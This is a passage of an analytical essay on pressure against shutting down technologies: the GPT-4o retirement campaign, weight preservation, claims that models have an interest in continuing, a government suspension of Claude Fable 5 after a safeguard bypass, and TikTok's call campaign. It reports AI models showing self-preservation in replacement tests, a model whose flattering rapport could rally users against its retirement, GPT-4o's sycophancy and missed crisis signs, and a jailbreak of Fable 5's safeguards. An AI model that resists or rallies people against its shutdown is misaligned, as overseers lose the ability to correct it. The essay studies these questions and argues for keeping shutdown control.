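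On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. The campaign revived at once. A Change.org petition started in April 2025, before the first withdrawal, passed 20,000 signatures, and users posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions. When Altman appeared on a live podcast, the host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman replied that relationships with chatbots were no longer an abstract worry, but he didn't discuss the retirement.

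OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the planned date. Two weeks later, on 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, with signs, several hundred paper cranes and printed messages about how the model had helped people in their daily lives.

### Why the second decision held

At least five things had changed between the two rounds. OpenAI gave some of them as reasons, and the role of the others is inferred from the order of events.

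| | August 2025 | February 2026 | Did OpenAI give it as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days | Only indirectly: it said users had needed more time in August |
| Use of GPT-4o | Default model until that day | 0.1% of users a day, by OpenAI's count | Yes |
| Replacement | GPT-5, which many users found cold | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth, enthusiasm and style | Yes |
| Lawsuits over GPT-4o's effects | The first, that month | Several, including seven filed together | No |
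| Earlier fight over the same decision | None | One, which ended with a promise to let usage decide | It described the fight but did not cite the promise |

OpenAI said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its conversational style. It said it had since built what it learned from them into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, that almost everyone had switched, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. In terms of the earlier illustration, V had fallen because the replacement was closer to what people wanted, and C had fallen because far fewer customers were left to cancel.

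Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that the 0.1% figure meant about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. Other estimates of daily use would give a higher number. Campaigners also objected that OpenAI had kept the figure low, because every conversation started in a newer model unless the user switched by hand, and free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. If OpenAI counted free users in the total and, say, one user in twenty pays, then 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. That is still a small minority, but OpenAI used the figure to justify its decision and also controlled the settings that affected it.

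The lawsuits probably made OpenAI less willing to give in again, because each month GPT-4o stayed available could bring new claims. OpenAI was also aware of the problem, having said in August 2025 that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. But the retirement announcement doesn't mention the lawsuits or any danger to users. If safety was a reason, OpenAI chose to present the retirement as routine, which is easier to defend to people who love the product than saying it is bad for them.

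The August fight probably helped OpenAI too. OpenAI hadn't known then how attached its users were, and Altman seemed surprised. By January it knew who would object and what they would say, and could prepare answers. Altman's promise also gave it a rough condition for retiring the model, and the drop in usage met that condition. A second reversal would have taught users that they could always save a model by protesting loudly enough. OpenAI has not said that it reasoned this way.

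The amount of protest explains very little. Wu found that daily posts under the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, peaked around the February retirement, above the level of August 2025. But the August complaints were part of a wider revolt over GPT-5 that included people who cared about usage limits or other models and had no attachment to GPT-4o. By February most of these people had no reason to join in. That left only the committed users, and a company can lose a small group of users without much harm to its business, even if they are committed.

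### The campaign turns to open weights

On 2 February, eleven days before the retirement, some campaigners started a petition asking OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) under a licence for non-commercial research. By October it had 472 signatures, while the older petition asking OpenAI to keep the model in ChatGPT had 23,930.

Other users tried to rebuild GPT-4o through the API, but this was an imperfect substitute because on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that tracked the ChatGPT model. OpenAI has never offered a fixed copy from later than November 2024, so the version that many campaigners knew from 2025 was gone. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the earliest remaining version, from May 2024, and TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 14 January 2027 for the rest.

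In late July 2026 a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use. It argued that OpenAI's own safety report had rated the model a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. If OpenAI was not ready to decide, the coalition asked it at least to promise publicly not to delete the model. On 7 October a long-standing campaigner proposed a general policy of archiving retired models by publishing their weights while keeping the training data and methods secret. ITHome reported that OpenAI had not replied and that the campaigners' requests had become smaller over time.

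Open weights would spare OpenAI the cost of running the model, so for the company the requests did become smaller. But for anyone who might one day need to shut a system down, releasing the weights is the largest request of all, because a company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The low ratings also don't cover the harm alleged in the lawsuits, which concerns emotional dependence. Releasing GPT-4o might still be fairly safe, since much more capable open models exist. The danger is the precedent that a popular enough model is released when it is retired, because the next popular model may be more dangerous.

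### Two studies of what campaigners wrote

Lai (2026) studied the first round in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. She collected all 1,482 English-language posts on X, from 381 accounts, that carried the campaign's hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read each post and marked it for ten themes. About 13% of posts expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning the user had built GPT-4o into their work. About 27% expressed relational attachment, meaning the user treated it as a companion, and 6% expressed both. Nearly three in five posts fitted none of the themes.

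Lai then asked what turned private disappointment into a public demand. Using lists of words and phrases, she scored each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice, and noted whether it contained a protest framed in terms of rights, consent or a say in decisions. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7% contained such a protest, compared with 14.9% of the others. Nearly all of the difference came from the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which contained such a protest. Posts that mentioned lost choice were not noticeably more likely to express grief or betrayal.

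Lai's explanation is that people resist a restriction more when somebody openly imposes it on them, and that removing the option to pick GPT-4o gave grieving users and those who were only inconvenienced a common complaint. This is plausible and fits OpenAI's success in the second round, when it gave notice and offered more settings. But 31 posts are very few, as Lai acknowledges, and the ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the collection, so one or two prolific people could have produced much of the pattern. People who write "forced" may also be people who tend to write about rights anyway.

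Lai also noticed that few campaigners talked about moving to another company's chatbot. One wrote that a companion named Rui was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. People who believe this can't take their companion elsewhere, so protest is their only option. She recommends giving users alternatives before retiring a model, such as an archive, optional access to the old version, or a way to carry part of the relationship over to a new one.

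Wu's study, an independent researcher's preprint from August 2026, covers both rounds. Its dataset contains 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026. Wu wrote detailed definitions of each category and had GPT-4o mini apply them to the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify.

The most common theme, at 15.3% of these posts, was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it. Experiences with GPT-4o came next at 14.9%, followed by organising the campaign (10.9%), users' rights and AI governance (9.7%), and what made GPT-4o distinctive (9.5%). Only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives, which supports Lai's observation. Wu could not assign a theme to another 23%.

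Four in ten posts gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% cited trust and an ongoing relationship, 31% cited GPT-4o's style and the quality of its answers, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% cited the lack of an equal replacement. A post could be counted under two reasons. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, 42% asked for GPT-4o back, 3.5% asked for long-term preservation (including open weights), and about 1% asked for compensation.

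These percentages are provisional. Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, by comparing how five models and one human coded the same 200 posts. Agreement was moderate to good for the main categories. Nobody has yet checked the themes or the demands this way. Both studies also cover only people who used one hashtag on one platform, and the accounts in Wu's sample posted an average of about ten times each. A decision-maker who followed Lohmann's rule and looked at how many moderates turned out would not find many in these samples.

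### GPT-4o's own part in the campaign

Neither study can establish whether GPT-4o caused any of the protest, because neither author had the conversations that came before the posts. A user whose chatbot had proposed a campaign could have written the same message as a user who thought of it independently. Lai kept posts from automated accounts in her collection, and Wu chose not to guess at motives. Neither tried to determine how many posts ChatGPT had written. Some GPT-4o users had let their spiral personas post for them that summer, but nobody has shown that these accounts made up much of the Keep4o campaign.

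There is better evidence that GPT-4o shaped the pressure to keep it. Many campaigners said they were defending a relationship, and GPT-4o's manner made that relationship feel real to them. OpenAI had withdrawn an update in April 2025 because it made GPT-4o flatter people too much. A model trained to answer more drily would probably have had fewer defenders.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the common complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. The study ran fourteen scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies on scales designed around clinical practice. All three models averaged between 8.7 and 8.8 out of 10 for empathy. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing a crisis (9.2 against 8.4 for GPT-4o) and slightly worse at avoiding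 advice that should come from professionals (9.3 against 9.7). In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

The crisis result is a real argument for retiring GPT-4o. Its users were badly placed to notice the problem, since a conversation in which the model misses a warning sign still feels pleasant. The empathy result is weaker. Every model scored near the top of the scale, which left the judge little room to register a difference, and scripted users can't respond to warmth by opening up. The comparison also used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2, the actual replacement. People may well have lost something that the test doesn't measure. Keeman and Keeman also cite another researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead users to oppose its retirement, which would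 make attachment a safety problem even if the model never mentions retirement.

### A standing rule for retirement

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it will remove another popular model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from ChatGPT on 23 December, giving users about a month's notice. This time it also stated a general rule. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes the company as saying that when new models arrive, it will "generally continue to retire models that are two generations back". OpenAI said this frees computing power so that more people can use its better models.

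Users protested again over GPT-5.6. Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) reports hundreds of posts on X and Reddit asking OpenAI to keep the model. The objections were mostly practical. Some people thought the newer models summarised too much and lost nuance in writing, and others said that only GPT-5.6 was usable for cybersecurity research. A few said it felt like losing a friend. ASCII.jp reports that Reddit users suggested keeping a menu of old models with a usage cap or an extra charge. The reaction suggests that part of any such campaign is ordinary irritation at losing a good tool, and that a company should expect some protest even when few users are emotionally attached to the model.

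A standing rule should reduce pressure in three ways. Users have no reason to feel singled out, because every model is retired in turn. The rule also gives people notice not to build their work or personal lives around one version, which keeps V lower when the retirement date comes. And it gives the company more reason to refuse exceptions, since each one would encourage users of the next model to ask for the same.

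OpenAI's version is a weak commitment. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions, OpenAI decides what counts as a generation, and users learned of the rule in the same announcement that applied it to a model they liked. The reaction to GPT-5.6 is also poor evidence of whether the rule worked, because fewer people seem to have treated that model as a companion. Longer notice may help as much as the rule does. Businesses and developers who use the API usually get six months, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), while ChatGPT subscribers got fifteen days for GPT-4o and about a month for GPT-5.6.

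The rule is also little help in an emergency. It governs old models that the company wants to replace anyway. A dangerous fault is more likely to be discovered in a new model, but the rule protects new models for two generations, and their users have no replacement ready. In 2025, Platformer's Casey Newton argued that companies should give several months' warning before withdrawing a model, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. A retirement policy that includes this exception from the beginning would at least prevent users from treating the notice period as a promise.

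### Preserving weights and interviewing models

Anthropic has tried to make retirement less final. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every model it had released, and of those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it also interviews it about its development and use and any preferences it has for future models. Anthropic records the answers but doesn't promise to act on the preferences.

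Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4's behaviour in replacement tests as one reason for keeping the weights of retired models. It said training should make models respond better to being replaced, but it also wanted to handle real retirements in ways that models would find less troubling. The other reasons were users' attachment to old models, the models' value to researchers, and uncertainty about whether models have welfare that matters morally. In the inequality from *Corrigibility*, keeping the weights may raise c, the payoff from shutting down, for a model that prefers storage to deletion. It is unknown how much it raises c, or whether current models' preferences are stable enough for this to make sense.

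The promise should also calm some users, because a retirement that the company can reverse is much harder to call a killing. It is the smallest thing the opensource4o coalition asked OpenAI for, and it costs little compared with keeping a model in service. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number. *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* praises the policy as going further than any other lab's, but replies that OpenAI manages to offer about a hundred models through its API.

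Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the costs and risks of retiring models. Paying users can still talk to the model, and Anthropic gave it a blog after it said in its interview that it would like to go on writing. This is kind to the model's admirers and may be useful to researchers. But if companies make exceptions for the models with the most devoted followers, a model can survive by being loved, which is the selection effect described earlier.

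Preserving a model's weights can also prolong a campaign to bring it back, because supporters can ask again whenever the company gets a new executive or owner. That is tolerable for a harmless chatbot. Keeping a model that was shut down because it was dangerous is riskier, because someone could steal the weights or future management could switch it back on. A preservation promise therefore needs to specify in advance who can approve a restart, and on what evidence.

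### Whether a model has an interest in continuing

So far, the losses in V have been losses to people. If a model has interests of its own, its loss belongs in V too, and a decision-maker who ignored it would be making a mistake rather than resisting pressure. Insulation doesn't address this argument because it affects only C.

Tessera and Janus (2025), who work at Anima Labs, a group that opposes retiring language models, take the campaigners' side in *On Deprecations*. They call retirement wrong because it is wholly or partly irreversible and closes off options too early. This argument is appealing partly because it applies even when a company doesn't know whether its model has interests. The company can keep the model available now and change its mind later, but it may be unable to undo a mistaken retirement. Anima Labs also rejects the argument from cost, saying that computing costs fall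 when demand falls and that Anthropic could let Amazon's cloud service run old models for customers who pay in advance. Outside groups have offered to look after retired models while protecting the company's trade secrets.

Yoshua Bengio, an influential AI researcher, thinks that recognising such interests in law would be a serious mistake. The Guardian's *AI Showing Signs of Self-Preservation* (2025) reports his argument that advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that people must keep the ability to shut them down. He says people would not be allowed to do so if AI systems had rights. Public support for such rights could be large. In a poll by the Sentience Institute, a US think tank that favours moral rights for all sentient beings, nearly four in ten American adults supported legal rights for a sentient AI.

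Anthropic and Bengio draw on similar experimental results and reach different but compatible conclusions. A company can treat a model's resistance to replacement as a reason to retire it gently and also as a reason never to give it a veto. The results don't show whether the model has interests. A system trained on human writing would produce pleas for its life whether or not it had anything at stake. Its answers in a retirement interview are weak evidence too, because the company asking the questions also trained the model.

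Much of the practical conflict depends on the kind of shutdown. A rule against deleting models would do little to weaken the control that Bengio wants to keep, because a company could still suspend a model within minutes, but a rule that a model must stay in service would weaken it a great deal. The irreversibility argument is strongest against deletion and weakest against suspension, which a company can lift the next day. Anima Labs wants more than storage, though. If a model's interest is in running, not just being stored, preserving its weights would do little to satisfy that interest, just as indefinite sedation would do little to satisfy a person. Nobody currently knows how to find out whether a model has such an interest. In the meantime, a company can promise not to delete a model and still refuse to let anyone, including the model, delay its suspension.

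## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

OpenAI chose when to retire GPT-4o and had months to prepare for complaints. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend a new model, Claude Fable 5, three days after its launch. Security experts, members of Congress, foreign politicians and a customer objected. The government withdrew the order after eighteen days, but it had been negotiating with Anthropic throughout, so the withdrawal doesn't by itself show that the objections worked.

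### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought this up during a White House call about something else, and that officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not just Anthropic's.

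Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official says the government begged Anthropic for hours to work with it and used export controls as a last resort. A person close to Anthropic says that nobody begged or even asked and that the company got a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat. Both sides agree that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to officials that day and disputed how serious the bypass was.

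The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

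The suspension was therefore much wider than the restriction the government had ordered. If Anthropic had been able to identify American users, many American security teams would have kept Fable 5 and had less reason to protest. A developer that can cut off only the users whose access is the problem will face fewer opponents when it has to restrict a model.

### The open letter and its critics

Over the weekend Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatories on the evening of Sunday 14 June. Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026) reported more than 50 on 15 June, and *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026),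 a Reuters story published in Dawn, reported more than 80 on 16 June. SC Media had counted 126 by about the same day, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives.

The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Security teams have to find flaws in their software before they can fix them, and Fable 5 helped them do it. Attackers could find flaws with other models, including Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could demonstrate a flaw but that only the Mythos models could turn such a demonstration into a complete automated attack. The letter also asked for regulation based on scientific evidence and made through a democratic process, with "appropriate time given to remediate" (Defense One, 2026).

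Some security specialists were unimpressed by the letter. Davi Ottenheimer also opposed the order, but criticised signatories who had described Mythos as a threat and were now playing down what it could do. Zack Korman said the letter's claims contradicted each other, and he had a point. If other models are nearly as good as Fable 5, attackers gain little from it, but defenders also lose little by using another model for a few weeks. The signatories could answer that defenders need every small advantage because attackers ignore restrictions. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how many flaws went unfixed during the suspension, or how many attacks it prevented.

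### Lawmakers, customers and allies

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. They asked him twelve questions, with a deadline of 26 June, but didn't ask him to restore the models. They wanted to know which laws he was relying on, what technical evaluations he had, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, what criteria would be used to decide when the models came back, and who would decide.

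Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that access away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some European politicians responded by calling for AI systems that Washington could not switch off.

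There is no evidence that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 organised any part of its own defence. Both models were offline before the open letter appeared, so neither could talk to its public users while the letter circulated. People objected because they wanted a useful tool back, disliked how the government had acted, or both.

### The government's security grounds

The government gave no official public explanation in the first week (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*). Reporters learned of at least three concerns from copies of Lutnick's letter and from officials who spoke anonymously. Officials believed that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, and a White House official said they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China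 and Russia would use the models. Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

The government had reason to be alarmed. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on those safeguards working. Outside researchers had got past some of them within two days. A suspension is also easy to reverse, and few people could have come to depend on such a new model.

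Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed nothing special. Its safeguards deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin around the dangerous ones. The company said that Amazon's researchers had got answers to requests in this margin but had not reached anything dangerous. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models tested, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

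Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. They are still good evidence about what Amazon's report contained, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have made possible. An official with a few hours to decide could not know whether someone would soon extend it to more dangerous tasks. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but it expected that someone eventually would.

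Anthropic's bad relations with the government made the stated grounds harder to trust. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. EFF, a digital civil-liberties group, called the order a further step in the administration's "war on Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, denied any connection to the earlier dispute. Because the reasons for the order were not published, outsiders could not tell who was right.

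### How little insulation the order had

The president can fire Lutnick at any time, and Lutnick's department acted alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that this kind of letter doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that he was there to defend his budget. The bureau wanted to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, so the lawmakers questioning him about Anthropic also had a say over that funding.

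The order had no clear trigger. The regulation Lutnick cited lets the department act on an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence will obtain a technology, but the department did not say what made this risk unacceptable or what would make it acceptable again. On 13 June Sacks wrote that the government hoped to lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the safety issue. But according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible for any current model. Anthropic could meet Sacks's condition in a couple of weeks but might never meet the stricter one.

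Officials heard from Amazon and the National Security Agency before the decision. They also heard from Amodei by telephone, but held no hearing at which Anthropic could examine and answer the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Nobody seems to have asked the security teams that would lose the model, so officials learned about their loss (part of V in the earlier illustration) from an open letter.

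The department published no timetable for reviewing the order. Congress could have overridden it by passing a law, but that takes far longer than eighteen days. Lutnick eventually reversed his own decision after private negotiations. When he partly relaxed the order on 26 June, he kept the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

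The government also improvised these arrangements after the model was in use. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later his Commerce Secretary imposed a licence requirement on one company. The legal basis was uncertain too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies three times since 2009 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control such access, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

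Meyer and Sitaraman described this way of governing in *Presidential Regulation* (2025), before the dispute began. In their account, presidents increasingly regulate the economy directly, using their own powers over foreign affairs, national security and emergencies. Courts defer to presidents more than to agencies, and the procedures that slow agencies down don't apply. They conclude that the results are less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary regulation. They also warn, in a passage that Jotwell quotes, that the president "decides which outside interest groups to consult".

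*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies Meyer and Sitaraman's criticism to the Anthropic order as part of its case for a new expert agency. The criticism doesn't fit perfectly, because a department issued the order under powers that Congress had given to it, not to the president. But the order shared the main weaknesses Meyer and Sitaraman describe. Officials acted privately, on national-security grounds, against one company, and changed course within weeks.

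### Why the government reversed itself

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Public pressure, better safeguards and promises of future cooperation could each explain the reversal.

The evidence that public pressure influenced the government is mostly timing. The open letter, the House letter and the lawsuit all came before the government relented, and it first relaxed the controls on the day the lawmakers had set for a reply. But Sacks had already said, before the open letter appeared, that the government wanted to lift the controls. Two days after the letter appeared, talks between Anthropic and the government were at an impasse. By 18 June, the day of the House letter, Politico was reporting that the two sides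 were working on a deal. Officials rarely admit that critics changed their minds, so their silence proves little. The protests may have made officials want a deal sooner, but no available document shows this.

The technical explanation has more direct evidence. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and replies, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often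 during ordinary programming.

The evidence for bargaining is equally good. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". DW reports that his letter of 30 June again tied the decision to commitments by the company. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to important new models, assign staff to work with them, and provide computing power for government research. It also had strong commercial reasons to settle. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the company was preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about a government that could turn off its models at will.

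The order in which the models returned helps distinguish between these explanations. Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and only organisations the government had approved could use it. An agreement about who could use Mythos 5 can explain this, whereas a new filter for Fable 5 can't. Fable 5, which was open to anyone, returned only after Anthropic had built the new filter. Most likely, the government wanted both the filter and the commitments, and public pressure at most affected how quickly it accepted them.

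On this reading, the government gave up the suspension but gained influence over later releases. On the day the government partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate voluntarily. But using a suspension as leverage makes it harder to defend, because critics can reasonably ask whether officials are waiting for safety or for concessions. In an August letter, a group of senators complained that the department and Anthropic had settled the matter "outside of public view" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

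### Opposition within days, and a fair complaint

The open letter appeared five days after Fable 5's launch, whereas GPT-4o's users had more than a year to grow attached to that model. A regulator cannot count on avoiding a fight by suspending a model before people depend on it, because a new model can already have supporters among users of earlier ones. The people who objected to losing Fable 5 already used AI to find software flaws and immediately saw what a better model was worth to them. Many knew one another, had public reputations, and could explain their loss in terms that officials would take seriously.

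Critics also objected that the officials had not said what standard they were applying or how a company could meet it, which was a problem whether or not Fable 5 was safe. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law. People who disagreed about the risk could therefore share a complaint about the process, and the government had no good answer to it.

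An emergency suspension can be fast even when the criteria for it are published. A law could let officials suspend a model within hours, require them to give the developer their evidence within a few days, and end the suspension automatically unless they justified renewing it at a hearing. The protests would then be about whether the model met the criteria, which technical evidence can help to answer.

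Anthropic has begun drafting part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, the bypass would score very low on the first measure. With a scale like this, both sides could have argued about specific measures on 12 June. But the companies are writing a scale that could take their own models off the market, and the published outline doesn't propose a score at which a government should suspend a model.

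## TikTok: a product that asked its users to fight its shutdown

Claude Fable 5 was already offline when its supporters organised, so Anthropic could not have used the model to rally them. TikTok stayed online through almost all of the fight over its future, and its owner used the app to ask users to call Congress just before a committee vote. Any company that runs a popular chatbot could use it in the same way.

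TikTok is a short-video app with more than 170 million users in the United States. Its parent company, ByteDance, operates partly in China and must help the Chinese government with intelligence work if asked. American officials feared that Beijing could collect users' data or influence what they watched. The proposed shutdown would apply only in the United States, and ByteDance could avoid it by selling the app.

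### The notice and the calls

On 5 March 2024, members of both parties introduced a House bill to bar American app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. Calls began to flood congressional offices the next night. Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) traces them to a notice in the app that warned of a "total ban". TikTok asked users for their ZIP codes, then directed them to call their representative and demand a no vote.

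The House China Select Committee (2024) later complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, that some users had to restart the app or make a call to get back to their videos. TikTok said users could close the notice by tapping an X or swiping it away, according to Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam*. Semafor reported that some offices received as many as 50 calls. Congressional offices have only a few telephone lines, and at least one turned its phones off, although 50 calls is a tiny number for an app with 170 million users.

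The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 on 7 March, while the calls were still arriving. The full House passed it 352 to 65 on 13 March. TikTok then sent users another alert, this time asking them to call their senators, as NTD's *TikTok Urges Users to Call Congress After House Passes Bill* (2024) describes.

In April, House leaders tied a revised bill to military aid for Ukraine and Israel. The House approved the part of the package containing the bill by 360 to 58 on 20 April, and the Senate passed the whole package by 79 to 18 three days later, according to Radio Free Asia's *Biden signs TikTok ban bill* (2024). President Biden signed it on 24 April. Because the bill was tied to the aid, a senator who wanted to spare TikTok had to vote against both, which gave the bill some protection from callers.

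### Why the calls failed in Congress

Several legislators treated the calls as evidence for the bill. Ashley Hinson, a Republican from Iowa, told the House that "TikTok's gross stunt proved our point" and asked what would happen if the app announced on election day that the elections were cancelled (Congressional Record, *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, 2024). In terms of the earlier illustration, the campaign raised C, the political cost of acting, but it also raised legislators' estimate of p, the probability of harm, because they were worried about this kind of influence over Americans.

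The calls were also easy to discount. TikTok had supplied the message and the telephone number, so calling took little effort and showed little about how much the caller cared. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the bill's Democratic sponsor, said that children had called and asked what Congress was. According to Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*, other callers told staff that they spent their whole day on the app. That would not have reassured anyone worried about the app's hold on its users.

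It is less certain that the campaign made the bill more likely to pass. Axios linked the unanimous committee vote to members' anger about the calls. But the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *TikTok on the Clock* (2024) records that members had attended a classified hearing with intelligence officials earlier that day, and the bill had support from both parties before anyone called. Legislators who already favour a bill also have good reason to say that the lobbying against it has backfired.

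The callers' objections had more merit than the bill's sponsors admitted. Mike Gallagher, its Republican sponsor, called TikTok's description of the bill as a ban "an outright lie", because ByteDance could sell the app. But TikTok later argued in court that it could not complete a sale in the time allowed, and the government did not dispute this. Some members of Congress also took users' losses seriously. Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, opposed the bill partly because small businesses relied on the app and the bill did not guarantee that service would continue.

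Congress softened the deadline between March and April 2024. The House's first version gave ByteDance 180 days to sell TikTok, while the final law, which Biden signed on 24 April, gave it 270. With the shorter limit, a shutdown could have come on 21 October, two weeks before the presidential election. The longer one moved that date to 19 January 2025, the day before the inauguration. The change meant that no legislator had to face voters who had just lost TikTok, though Congress may only have wanted to give buyers more time.

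### The deadline passes

TikTok and a group of its users challenged the law as a violation of free speech. Donald Trump, then president-elect, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to delay it. According to the Free Speech Center, the Court's decision did not mention his request. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, issued on 17 January 2025, the justices accepted that an effective ban would burden users' speech. They still upheld the law unanimously because of the danger that a foreign adversary would collect users' data, and neither the users nor the incoming president could remove a justice over the decision.

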